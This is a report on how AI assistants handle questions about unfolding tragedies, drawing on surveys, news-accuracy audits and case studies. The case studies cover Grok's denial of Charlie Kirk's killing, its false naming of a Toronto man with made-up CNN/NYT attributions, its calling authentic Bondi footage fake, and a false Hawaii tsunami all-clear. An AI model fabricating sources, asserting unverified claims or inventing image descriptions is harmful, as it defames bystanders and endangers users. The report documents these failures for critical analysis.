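# How AI assistants should respond to tragedies still unfolding in the news

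## What makes a tragedy hard to answer questions about while it is still unfolding?

An unfolding tragedy is an event that has caused deaths or grave harm and whose basic facts, such as the death toll, the cause, and who did it and why, are not yet settled. A stabbing, a wildfire or a political killing fits this definition in its first hours, and some events still fit it weeks later. People used to take their early questions to neighbours, newsrooms and police telephone lines. Some now ask an AI assistant, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to write more of it. The best-known assistants, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, can all search the web.

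Questions about an unfolding tragedy are hard for anyone to answer because the facts keep changing. They are harder for AI assistants because of how assistants work and because an assistant can rarely tell who is asking.

### How many people ask an assistant

A small but growing minority of people get news from AI assistants. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a yearly international survey, puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, and at 17% among the youngest respondents. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports a separate survey in six countries, where the share using AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026.

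The newest American figures look higher because the question is looser. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did.

In a 2025 survey, only 1% of US adults said they go to a chatbot first when a story breaks, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 28% start with a search engine, up from 15% in 2018. But search engines now write answers too. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Google turns its summaries off for some news queries, particularly about breaking stories, and shows a row of press reports instead. The Reuters Institute notes that the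 summaries remain available for searches about the background to the news. None of these surveys measures how many people read an AI-written account of an attack within hours of it, but the share is probably well above 1% and well below 77%.

Those who do ask tend to believe the answer. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted what they got, yet Haner found that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots run into inaccurate information at least sometimes. Apparently people can notice errors and still trust the tool.

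### Some facts settle in minutes, others in months

The stabbing on a London-bound train near Huntingdon, in eastern England, on Saturday 1 November 2025 followed a common sequence. Police arrested two men at Huntingdon station eight minutes after the first emergency calls, so it was clear almost at once that an attack had happened and where. In their first statement, police said ten people were in hospital, nine of whom were "believed to have suffered life-threatening injuries" (Michigan Public, *10 people hospitalized after UK train stabbing attack, 9 with life-threatening injuries*, 2025). Counter-terrorism officers were supporting the investigation, and responders had used "Plato", the national code word for a possible marauding terror attack.

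Much of this had changed by Sunday. Police had withdrawn the code word, and a superintendent said there was "nothing to suggest this is a terrorist incident", according to CBS News' *British police say one man suspected in train stabbing* (2025). Life-threatening cases had dropped from nine to two, while the total injured had risen to eleven. One of the two arrested men had had no part in the crime, and police still gave no motive.

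Death tolls can be revised up or down. After a driver steered a pickup truck into a New Year's crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, NPR's *New Orleans mayor says New Year's Day incident was a 'terrorist attack'* (2025) reported ten dead. Authorities later announced fifteen dead, including the driver, and then fourteen victims, according to the Daily Sabah. Sri Lanka's count for the 2019 Easter bombings fell from 359 to 253 within four days because officials had counted some bodies twice (DW, *Sri Lanka lowers Easter attack death toll*, 2019). KQED's *Butte County Sheriff Reduces Camp Fire Death Toll by One, to 85* reports that three months after California's 2018 Camp Fire, coroner's investigators found that remains they had attributed to two people came from one. Reporting "at least ten dead" therefore claims more certainty than anyone can have, because it rules out a downward correction.

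This sequence is only a tendency. Nobody doubted that Hamas had carried out the attack of 7 October 2023, yet Israel took more than a month to lower the official death toll from about 1,400 to around 1,200. Wyoming Public Media's *Israel revises down its death toll from the Oct. 7 Hamas attacks* (2023) reports that a spokesperson told journalists even the new figure was "not a final number".

In most attacks, identifying the culprit takes longer than establishing the place or rough scale, and early mistakes about who did it can harm living people. Anyone who turned "police have arrested two men" into "two men did it" on the night of the Huntingdon stabbing accused an innocent person. In New Orleans, the FBI first thought the driver probably had help, but reversed that view a day later, according to ABC News' *FBI says driver in New Orleans rampage acted alone*. Surveillance video showed people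 standing near a cooler that held one of the driver's bombs, but investigators concluded that they had no connection with the attack.

Investigators usually establish the motive last. On 2 January the FBI described the New Orleans driver as "100% inspired" by the Islamic State group. Yet Michigan Public (2025) reported on 5 January that officials were still unsure of his motive and of why he had picked New Orleans. Both statements can be true, because investigators may know which group a man admired without knowing what prompted him to attack.

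The label "terror attack" depends on motive, which takes time to establish, but officials apply it early and do not always agree. At one press conference in New Orleans, the mayor said the city had suffered a terror attack, while an FBI agent said "This is not a terrorist event", as Fox News reported. By the next day, the FBI agreed with the mayor.

The way an attack is carried out does not establish whether it was terrorism. A van driven into the crowd at Berlin's Pride festival in July 2026 killed one person and wounded 16, and police treated it as suspected terrorism, according to Sharman, Thornton and Tanno (2026), in *Berlin Pride deadly ramming believed to be Islamist terror attack*. A month later, a driver in Caen, in Normandy, ran into a group of people, and authorities believed the act was deliberate. Tageblatt's *Tödliche Fahrt in Menschenmenge in Caen* (2026) reported no suspicion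 of terrorism and no clear motive.

Sometimes investigators have to work out a suspect's motive without being able to question him. CBS News' *Gunman behind mass shooting in Krakow, Poland, dies in hospital, police say* (2026) reported that senior Polish officials called a shooting that killed six people in Krakow in November 2026 an "act of terror", and that the suspect soon died of his injuries. Police had also found his father, mother and sister dead, according to ABC News' *Deadly mass shooting in Poland investigated as terror act, prosecutor says* (2026).

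### How an assistant answers a question about today

The language model inside an assistant learns from text that stops at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. When a user asks about something that happened this morning, the system therefore has to decide whether to search the web, a step known as search routing. If it wrongly decides not to, the model answers from old text alone. If it does search, it finds web pages and gives them to the model, a step called retrieval. The model then writes an answer, usually in the same even tone regardless of the pages' age and quality.

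Assistants depend heavily on web search to answer questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial assistants over fourteen days in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on fresh articles from six regional BBC services. Every model's cutoff fell before the test period. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89–97% with web search on and 51–61% with it off.

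The lower range is surprisingly high for systems with no access to the day's news. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would give 20%. Older text could cover the background needed for some questions, such as the date on which a Turkish district split from its neighbour. The rest of the score presumably comes from informed guessing, which is harmless in an exam. But when someone asks about a vehicle that has just hit a crowd, guessing from the pattern of earlier attacks might well produce the answer "terrorism" for both Berlin and Caen, with equal plausibility.

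Such results are also hard to apply to tragedies because Suzgun and colleagues scored the answers against facts in same-day reports. That is a sensible way to test whether an assistant can find the news, but not whether the news was right. On the night of the Huntingdon stabbing, the answer "nine people have life-threatening injuries" would have been scored as correct.

Retrieval also works only if reliable sources exist. In the first hour after an attack, many people search for information but almost nobody has published anything reliable. This creates a data void, in which rumour fills the search results. Reporters gradually fill the void with better information, but the early pages stay online. NPR's report from the first morning in New Orleans, with its toll of ten, remained on a Florida station's website long after the count had changed. Even a single page can contain conflicting figures.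 The CBS News article on Huntingdon lists one person still in life-threatening condition near the top and two further down, probably because an editor updated one passage and missed the other. A model that receives this page has to choose one number or report both.

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Nearly all the claims that an assistant introduces with "police have confirmed" should turn out to be true, but a fair number of those it introduces with "early reports suggest" may turn out to be false, even if the assistant reported them in good faith. When British police said that nine people were *believed* to have life-threatening injuries, they were giving an estimate, and an assistant that leaves out "believed" presents that estimate as a fact.

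Abstention is narrower than refusal. The assistant says that something is not known, or declines to assert it, but still helps with the rest. For example, an assistant could have declined to give a motive for the Huntingdon stabbing and still told the user where the train had stopped, that police had made arrests, and which railway line to avoid.

### Four kinds of people, one question

Someone who asks "Was it a terror attack?" may be an onlooker, who is somewhere safe and wants to understand what happened. Onlookers probably send most of the questions, although none of the surveys sorts users this way. Across 45 markets, people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask follow-up questions (42%), get the latest news (35%) and check how reliable a source is (33%). An onlooker can wait for the answer, so being told "Police have not said" does them very little harm.

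Someone who asks whether an attack is terrorism may be in danger. Passengers on the Huntingdon train hid in the toilets, and someone hiding there who asked about terrorism would probably want to know whether there were more attackers and whether it was safe to come out. In Berlin, the police were still hunting the driver when the first reports appeared. "Police are treating it as suspected terrorism" would have answered the literal question accurately, but someone two streets away needed to know that the attacker was at large. A similar problem arose on the first morning in New Orleans, when the FBI was examining at least one suspected explosive device and the city's emergency information service was telling people to stay away from the area.

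A third person may be looking for a brother or daughter who was on Bourbon Street and is not answering the phone. NPR's report that ambulances had taken the injured to five local hospitals matters more to them than how the attack is classified. Changes in the toll also affect them differently, because each revision may include or exclude the person they are looking for.

Some users want to provoke the assistant, perhaps into a quotable verdict against a religion, a party or a government before there is any evidence. They usually ask a loaded question, worded to draw out a political judgement or to assign blame. Politically pointed questions are likely even if few users mean to provoke. The Reuters Institute finds that 16% of people on the far left and 15% of those on the far right use chatbots for news, compared with 10% overall, and links this to their stronger interest in news.

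An assistant sees only text. Earlier messages or a mention of a street or a missing relative may help show who is asking, but often the assistant has only one short line. People also change roles. A woman who cannot reach her brother may ask whose fault it is as angrily as a provocateur would, and treating her as a troublemaker would be cruel. An answer to a question without context therefore has to be tolerable for all four readers, which is harder than being accurate for one of them.

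Designers of AI assistants have to decide what an assistant should withhold, what it should cite and how it should sound while a tragedy is unfolding. An assistant that shares too much can wrongly link a bystander to a massacre, but withholding too much can keep people from learning that a gunman is still free.

Linking to an official source is not enough. In New Orleans, an assistant could have cited either the mayor or the FBI and given opposite answers. Readers also often won't check the links. In 27 markets surveyed by the Reuters Institute, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, but only 4% say they always or often click through to the original reports. The answer itself therefore needs to give the source and time of each claim.

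The right tone depends on who is asking, which the assistant cannot see. An onlooker may welcome several paragraphs on what investigators do and do not know, but a passenger hiding from a man with a knife can use only a sentence or two, starting with what to do.

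## What have assistants told people during recent attacks and disasters?

The main mistakes assistants have made during recent tragedies are denying that a real event happened, accusing the wrong person, misjudging authentic photos and videos, and giving outdated or wrong safety information. Most of the known examples come from Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X. Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post, and it replies in public, where journalists can read the answer. Other assistants mostly answer in private, so nobody outside the companies knows how often they make the same mistakes.

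### The killing of Charlie Kirk

Charlie Kirk, a conservative American activist, was taking questions from a crowd of about 3,000 at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025 when someone shot him from a rooftop. Connecticut Public's *33 hours* (2025) puts the shot at 12:23 pm local time. President Trump announced Kirk's death at 2:40 pm.

For the rest of that day, officials contradicted one another about whether they had caught anyone. About 25 minutes after the shot, the university told students that a suspect was in custody. At 2:45 pm the local mayor said the shooter was still at large, according to WIND's *A timeline of Charlie Kirk's assassination and the arrest of a suspect*. At 4:00 pm the governor said a "person of interest" was in custody, and at 4:21 pm the FBI director wrote that police had "the subject". At 4:30 pm authorities told a news conference that they had no one in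 custody. At 5:59 pm the FBI director announced that police had released the man. Officials had detained and released two people, neither with any known tie to the shooting, according to the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Updates on Charlie Kirk Shooting at UVU* (2025).

Police took the accused man into custody at about 10 pm on Thursday, and officials named him on Friday morning. He has not been convicted. Babineau and Tucker (2026) report in *Here's what unfolded in court* that he pleaded not guilty and that a judge has sent the case to trial.

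Grok's first known mistake was to deny the shooting. Soon after videos began to spread, a user asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok treated the clip as a comedy roast and replied, "Yes, he survives this one easily". When the user pointed out the gunshot wound to Kirk's neck, Grok called the footage a "meme video with edited effects", according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*. Another reply that day mentioned that news outlets and Trump had confirmed the death, but still described it as a meme. Grok must have written that reply after 2:40 pm, and the reply included the correct facts, so a lack of information can't explain the error.

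Grok gave wrong answers about Kirk's death even after giving correct ones, so it is hard to say when it corrected itself. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Grok eventually said Kirk was dead, then told someone on Thursday morning that he was "alive and active as of today". Engadget found that Grok's replies seemed to reflect his death by Thursday morning. These reports may both be right, because Grok writes each reply separately and can answer one user correctly and the next incorrectly. CBS News counted a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok said Kirk was alive, and found others that called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax".

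Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, ran a bot on X that made the same mistake as Grok. On Thursday the bot wrote that Kirk was "still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025). CBS News found another post in which it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated. In January 2026, some assistants also wrongly denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

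Grok also falsely accused a 77-year-old retired banker who was at home in Toronto. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, traced the rumour to an X account that posed as a Fox television station in Reno, Nevada, apparently to earn advertising money. The man looked somewhat like someone police had briefly detained. Other users repeated the claim and credited "Fox", and one of their posts drew nearly three million views.

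Grok then attributed the rumour to major news outlets, telling one user that the man was the alleged suspect according to "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard found that none of the three had reported this. The mention of Fox probably came from the posts on X, which Grok uses as a source, but Grok appears to have added CNN and the New York Times itself. Someone who distrusted an anonymous post might well have believed a claim attributed to these outlets.

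Other Grok replies described the same claim as unconfirmed or discredited. CBS News identified ten posts in which Grok named a wrong suspect before officials released the real suspect's name. Grok eventually posted that it had made a mistake, but the wrong name and face had already spread across X. Futurism noted on Thursday that the posts accusing the banker seemed to have disappeared, while those claiming that Kirk had survived were still up.

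Late on Thursday evening, CBS News searched Google for the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shot. The AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, wrongly identified that person as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. The error was gone by Friday morning. Google said it might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context", so perhaps the system had combined pages that mentioned both the questioner and the manhunt. Another Google summary included the claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian database of supposed enemies. Pro-Kremlin sources cited the summary as evidence, but NewsGuard searched the database and did not find him.

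Grok's description of the video of Charlie Kirk's assassination as a meme lent support to a baseless rumour that someone had staged the video or generated it with AI. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the clips and found no sign of tampering, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. People can now easily dismiss real footage as AI-made, which researchers call the "liar's dividend", and an assistant that denies the footage is real makes this easier.

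Grok also altered evidence by producing "enhanced" versions of the blurry photos the FBI released during the manhunt. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one before warning that AI had distorted the man's face and clothes. Such a tool can't recover details the camera missed, so it makes them up. In a manhunt this is worse than blur, because people start looking for a face that doesn't exist. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reported that after the arrest, some people compared the suspect's mugshot with an AI-altered photo and wondered whether police had the right man. The article does not establish that Grok made that photo.

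### Bondi Beach

On Sunday 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and wounding dozens. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of the attackers, and a video of the struggle made him famous.

This case can't be reconstructed hour by hour. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), published on the Tuesday, doesn't give the times of Grok's posts. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is dated Monday, so at least some of the errors appeared within about a day of the attack.

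Nearly all of them concerned images. Grok described the video of al Ahmed and the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, "possibly to trim it", and suggested that it might be staged. It misidentified a photo of al Ahmed as one of an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days, and cited CNN among its sources. When users asked about footage of another scene from the attack, Grok said it showed Cyclone Alfred, which had hit Australia earlier that year.

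Neither AFP nor xAI has explained where these answers came from. They are oddly specific, so Grok may have matched the pictures to captions from unrelated posts, but this is a guess. It would explain why the mistakes do not resemble the rumours about Kirk. People started the accusation against the Toronto banker, whereas Grok could have mislabelled the Bondi video as showing a palm tree even if nobody had claimed it did.

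Grok corrected the cyclone answer only after another user pressed it to look again. This correction is not very reassuring, because language models tend to agree with users (known as sycophancy), and pressure may make a model drop a right answer as easily as a wrong one. AFP reported no correction of the palm tree or hostage claims.

Grok labelled an authentic photo of a survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". People on X were calling the man a "crisis actor", meaning someone who pretends to be a victim, and users shared Grok's reply as evidence. According to NewsGuard, whose findings AFP reported, some users also circulated an AI-generated picture of someone applying red paint to the man's face. They had made it with Nano Banana Pro, an image generator from Google.

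### The tsunami warnings of July 2025

A wrong answer about a culprit or a photo mostly harms the people it describes, but wrong safety information can endanger the person who asked.

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast triggered tsunami alerts around the ocean. The official warning centre in Honolulu issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm local time and downgraded it to an advisory after 10:30 pm. The waves reached the islands in the evening.

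That same evening, Grok told users on X that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm because data showed no significant waves, and that "Hawaii is safe". The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), reprinted from the San Francisco site SFGATE, found that Grok repeated the false all-clear several times and cited sources incorrectly. The report doesn't explain where the time of 3:23 pm came from. An exact time makes a false claim more convincing because it looks copied from an official bulletin.

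Four minutes after that post, Grok correctly told someone else that people were still evacuating and that Hawaii and parts of Alaska remained under a warning. So the correct information was available to Grok at almost the same time, and two people on the same coast could have received opposite instructions.

Some users also said that Google's AI Overviews had given them inaccurate information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. The evidence here is weaker, and one critic had added "+ai" to the search to force Google to show a summary, so ordinary users may not have seen it. Google replied that its search engine quickly picks up new web content, and that it was by then showing a dedicated alert to people who searched for the tsunami. If the alert comes directly from the authorities, it seems better than an AI summary, because no model has to paraphrase a warning that may change within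 minutes.

### False names in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon. A post on X that day said "police have confirmed" the shooter's identity and gave a name. Police had not released a name. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reviewed the press conference and the department's posts and found that the city's police chief had said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old from Bend.

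Two days later, a woman drove a pickup truck onto a soccer field in Wichita, Kansas, killing a six-year-old and a 35-year-old and injuring ten others. Someone on X named a sheriff's deputy as the driver, and the sheriff's office denied it the same day. No one had established that the incident was an attack, though some people may remember it as one. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) reported on 19 October that police had released the driver without charge and were waiting for toxicology results and an examination of the truck.

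There is no evidence that any assistant repeated either name. Neither Lead Stories article mentions an assistant, and no known news report on the Bend shooting describes one passing on the false name. The two cases do show what an assistant would have found by searching X in those hours. Like the Kirk rumour, the Bend post included a full name, a claim of official confirmation and a plea to spread the news.

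Even the fact checks could mislead a model. Both headlines put the false name close to the word "suspect", so a system that skims for a name could pick up the wrong one. The Bend article also gives the real suspect's name in two versions, one printed by a newspaper and one from a county spokesperson who apparently reversed the first and last names.

### Who was harmed, and who might have been

The best-documented harm is to the Toronto man. He learned of the accusation when his daughter rang in a panic and begged him to delete his social media accounts. Strangers sent messages calling him a "savage", and one told his daughter that they hoped God would make him live in pain. His wife was distressed. He reported the matter to the police and deleted his accounts, and so lost contact with people around the world he knew through volunteering for patients with a rare form of arthritis. CHCH's *Toronto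 man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk* adds that his face was still appearing beside the false claim a day later.

It is unclear how much of this Grok caused. The fake news account started the rumour, and people's posts spread it to millions. Nobody has shown that any of those who wrote to him had read Grok's version. Grok probably made things somewhat worse by attaching the names of three news organisations to the claim, but he would have had a terrible week even without Grok.

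People also feared violence. The rumour portrayed him as a registered Democrat from Utah while some right-wing influencers were calling for "retribution" against the left. None of the reports describes a physical attack on him.

Wider effects are harder to find. In *Ripple Effects of the Charlie Kirk Assassination in the Canadian Information Ecosystem*, Bridgman, Merkley and colleagues (2026) classed the killing's effect on public debate in Canada as a "minor" information incident, because the conspiracy theories and quarrels died down fairly quickly and had few bad consequences offline. They looked at all the misinformation together, so the damage from assistants alone must have been smaller still. But their finding is about effects on a country, and it doesn't lessen the harm to the one man whose name spread around the world.

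In the Bondi case, people used Grok's answer against a wounded man, according to reports, which don't record how this affected him. In Hawaii, someone who believed Grok's false all-clear could have gone back to the shore hours before the first waves arrived. There are no reports that anyone did, and the tsunami caused no major damage. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) treats the false all-clear as a danger to emergency communication in general, alongside the AI-generated videos of giant waves that spread within minutes of the alerts. That worry seems reasonable, but the Hawaii case shows only that harm was possible.

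### How the companies responded

Perplexity went furthest by removing its bot from X. Before that, one spokesperson had told CBS News that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate", and another had said that the bot on X lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere. Withdrawing a faulty product is a blunt remedy, but it at least stops the public errors.

Google told both CBS News and NewsGuard that the "vast majority" of searches on the subject returned accurate answers. That may be true, but Google gave neither of them a figure, so the claim is impossible to check. Google did say that the summary with the false claim about the Ukrainian database had broken its policies and that it was taking action.

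X and xAI mostly did not comment. X did not answer CBS News or SFGATE, and neither company responded to Engadget. When AFP asked xAI about Bondi, it received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". The closest thing to an apology over the tsunami was Grok's reply to a critic, "We'll improve accuracy." A chatbot's promise does not commit anyone, because the model does not control how its developers will change it.

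### Why Grok dominates the record

Grok may be far worse than its rivals, as these reports suggest, but the reports aren't enough to show it, because Grok's mistakes are far easier to find. A journalist can search X for its replies, count them and quote them. The same mistake by ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is found only if someone asks the question, notices that the answer is wrong and tells others.

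Assistants occasionally get breaking news wrong. After Kirk was killed, a columnist for JNS, a Jewish news agency, asked ChatGPT whether some rumours ChatGPT had listed about him were real. It replied that it had made them up as illustrations, and that Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated". The model most likely answered from old training text without searching the web. The columnist knew Kirk was dead and corrected it. If the user hadn't known, the exchange would probably have stayed private. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also got misinformation from several models when it asked them about fake images and false claims, so the problem is not confined to Grok.

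Counting news stories does not help much either, because several can come from one source. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* lists a dozen articles about the case, but six carry essentially the same headline as the AFP story that The Star ran, and another two are the same Mashable article on different sites. The database labels the event as having caused actual harm, and AI wrote the reasoning for that label.

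The reports also don't show how often assistants were wrong. CBS News found ten posts naming a wrong suspect and a dozen declaring Kirk alive, but nobody outside X knows how many replies about the shooting Grok wrote that week. If it wrote only a few hundred, the error rate was very high. Among hundreds of thousands of replies, those 22 posts might be rare mistakes, or they might be the few that reporters happened to find. The sample is also skewed because users tend to share absurd answers rather than dull, correct ones.

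Public replies deserve some extra scrutiny because many people can read and share them, as the survivor of the Bondi attack found. A private error reaches one person at a time and nobody else sees it to correct it, so the lack of reports about assistants after the Bend shooting is weak evidence that they did well. To find out how often assistants get such events wrong, researchers have to ask several of them the same questions and score every answer.

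## How accurate are assistants on fresh events, and where do the errors come from?

The best assistants now get most questions about the day's news right, as long as they search the web and find a good page. Most of their errors come from the search. But the tests behind these results covered facts that were mostly settled, and there are still no good figures for accuracy in the first hours of a tragedy.

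### A daily quiz on BBC news

The most systematic test of assistants on fresh news is the fourteen-day audit by Suzgun and colleagues. Each day they collected the top fifteen articles from each BBC service and used Gemini 3 Flash to turn them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service. The questions covered details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. The wrong options were hard to dismiss because they included numbers close to the right one and statements credited to the wrong person.

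On average, the six assistants chose the right option 88% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven.

People who ask an assistant about an attack don't give it five answers to choose from, so the researchers tested one day's questions both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% without them. Three language models graded the free answers and agreed on 95% of them, so the drop doesn't depend on one strict grader. The scores for each assistant come from the audit's project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues). A range means that the graders differed.

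| Assistant | With options, 9–22 February 2026 | With options, 6 April 2026 | Free answers, 6 April 2026 | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 92.7% | 78–79% | January 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 92.7% | 79% | November 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 97% | 82–86% | January 2025 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93.3% | 75–77% | January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 81.3% | 65–66% | September 2024 |
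| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 69.3% | 45–47% | October 2023 |

Grok 4 came second in February despite its poor record after the killing of Charlie Kirk and the attack at Bondi Beach, but the conditions were very different. The researchers sent Grok clearly worded questions about stories that the BBC had already reported. On X, people tagged it under unverified videos, and its sources included other people's posts. An assistant can apparently be excellent at looking up published facts and still do badly in a thread full of rumour.

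Every assistant did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. Even without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, the assistants got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, against 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). The models read Hindi well, but their searches often led to English pages with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7%, but one model answered 10% because it had found an English industry site that gave 10–12%.

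Two other things explain part of the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local and transport news, which the assistants handled poorly in every language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Someone asking in Hindi about a bus crash or a flood in their own district may still get a poor answer, because such events are local news and the best early details may never appear in English.

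### What judges found in whole answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked journalists to rate whole answers rather than check a single fact, as a quiz does. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. The journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

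That figure of nearly half covers several kinds of fault, and significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers. The most common fault was bad sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, which affected 31%. Gemini raised that average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers against 24% or less for the others. The raters were journalists with a stake in the result. Each broadcaster had told the assistants to use its own material where possible, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Journalists may well judge a misused source more harshly than other readers would.

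One of the questions was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Only the question of whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a higher rate, at 48%, while the rate for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup was 9%. The earthquake had struck about two months before the test, so there were plenty of reports. The assistants probably struggled because the death toll had kept changing, which left many figures on the web that had each been correct for a day or two.

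The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone. More refusals would not have helped anyone asking about Myanmar, who needed the latest official count, its date and a warning that it could change. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own tests.

In a larger study from May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models with the help of experts, collected 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It reported that 90% of their answers about the coming American midterm elections were flawed. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans towards a party or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained factual errors, according to Bloomberg Law's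 *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), as did about 30% of all the answers in the study.

Forum AI's ranking also differs from that of Suzgun and colleagues. In Forum AI's ranking, ChatGPT did best, with errors in about 9% of its answers, followed by Gemini (25%), Claude (41%) and Grok (43%). Newer models may explain part of the difference, since one of Forum AI's examples comes from GPT-5.5. The scoring matters too, because there are more chances to make a mistake in a long answer than in a single quiz question.

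AI judges scored the answers in Forum AI's study. Former officials, economists, journalists and other experts defined what a good answer looks like, and the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. They still disagreed on about one verdict in seven, so a rate as low as 9% is rather uncertain. Forum AI also supplies expert material to fill the gaps it finds in AI systems, so it has an interest in finding them. The two studies' results differ so much that neither ranking is a good basis for choosing an assistant for breaking news.

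The latest of these tests is more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six assistants about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December. Half of the 30 questions were neutral and half assumed the false story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the assistants debunked the story about three-quarters of the time on average. They also left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

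That comparison with search is useful because most studies measure assistants against perfect accuracy, not against what people would otherwise have used. But the AI summaries on search pages did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

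Some of the failed answers included a warning, but so far down that a frightened person reading on a phone would probably not reach it. Meta AI attributed a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers to a real French magazine, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

### Pictures from wars and attacks

Most of these tests used text questions about stories already reported or debunked. Full Fact's test came closer to the conditions of an unfolding tragedy. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to check, wrote a neutral question about each and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They asked just before publishing, so the assistants could not simply copy the charity's answer.

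In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, many of them about pictures of war or violence. After an arson attack on a Jewish charity's ambulances in London, Grok said that an AI-generated image showed the real scene. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake photo of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT gave a street, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it first. One Gemini model made the opposite mistake, dismissing real footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact check had appeared.

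Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its total of 39 can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected to the method, pointing out that the charity had used an interface for software developers, which differs from the ChatGPT that most people use. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. Google said the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims.

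OpenAI's point about links is strong. When asked about a picture of a supposed political rally in Wigan, one model described the back of a bus and another a car boot sale, which suggests that neither had seen the picture. But a model that can't open a link should say so, and these two made up descriptions. Google's defence is weaker because it ran its own check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the published fact checks could have supplied the answers. The check shows how the website performs once a correction exists, but is little evidence of how it performs in the hours before.

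Corrections helped in some cases. On the fake picture of a damaged aircraft window, every model that had been wrong gave the right answer after the fact check came out. In other cases, a model stayed wrong or replaced one error with another, as when Grok withdrew a false quotation from New York's mayor but then denied that he was the mayor.

### How an answer goes wrong

#### The assistant does not search

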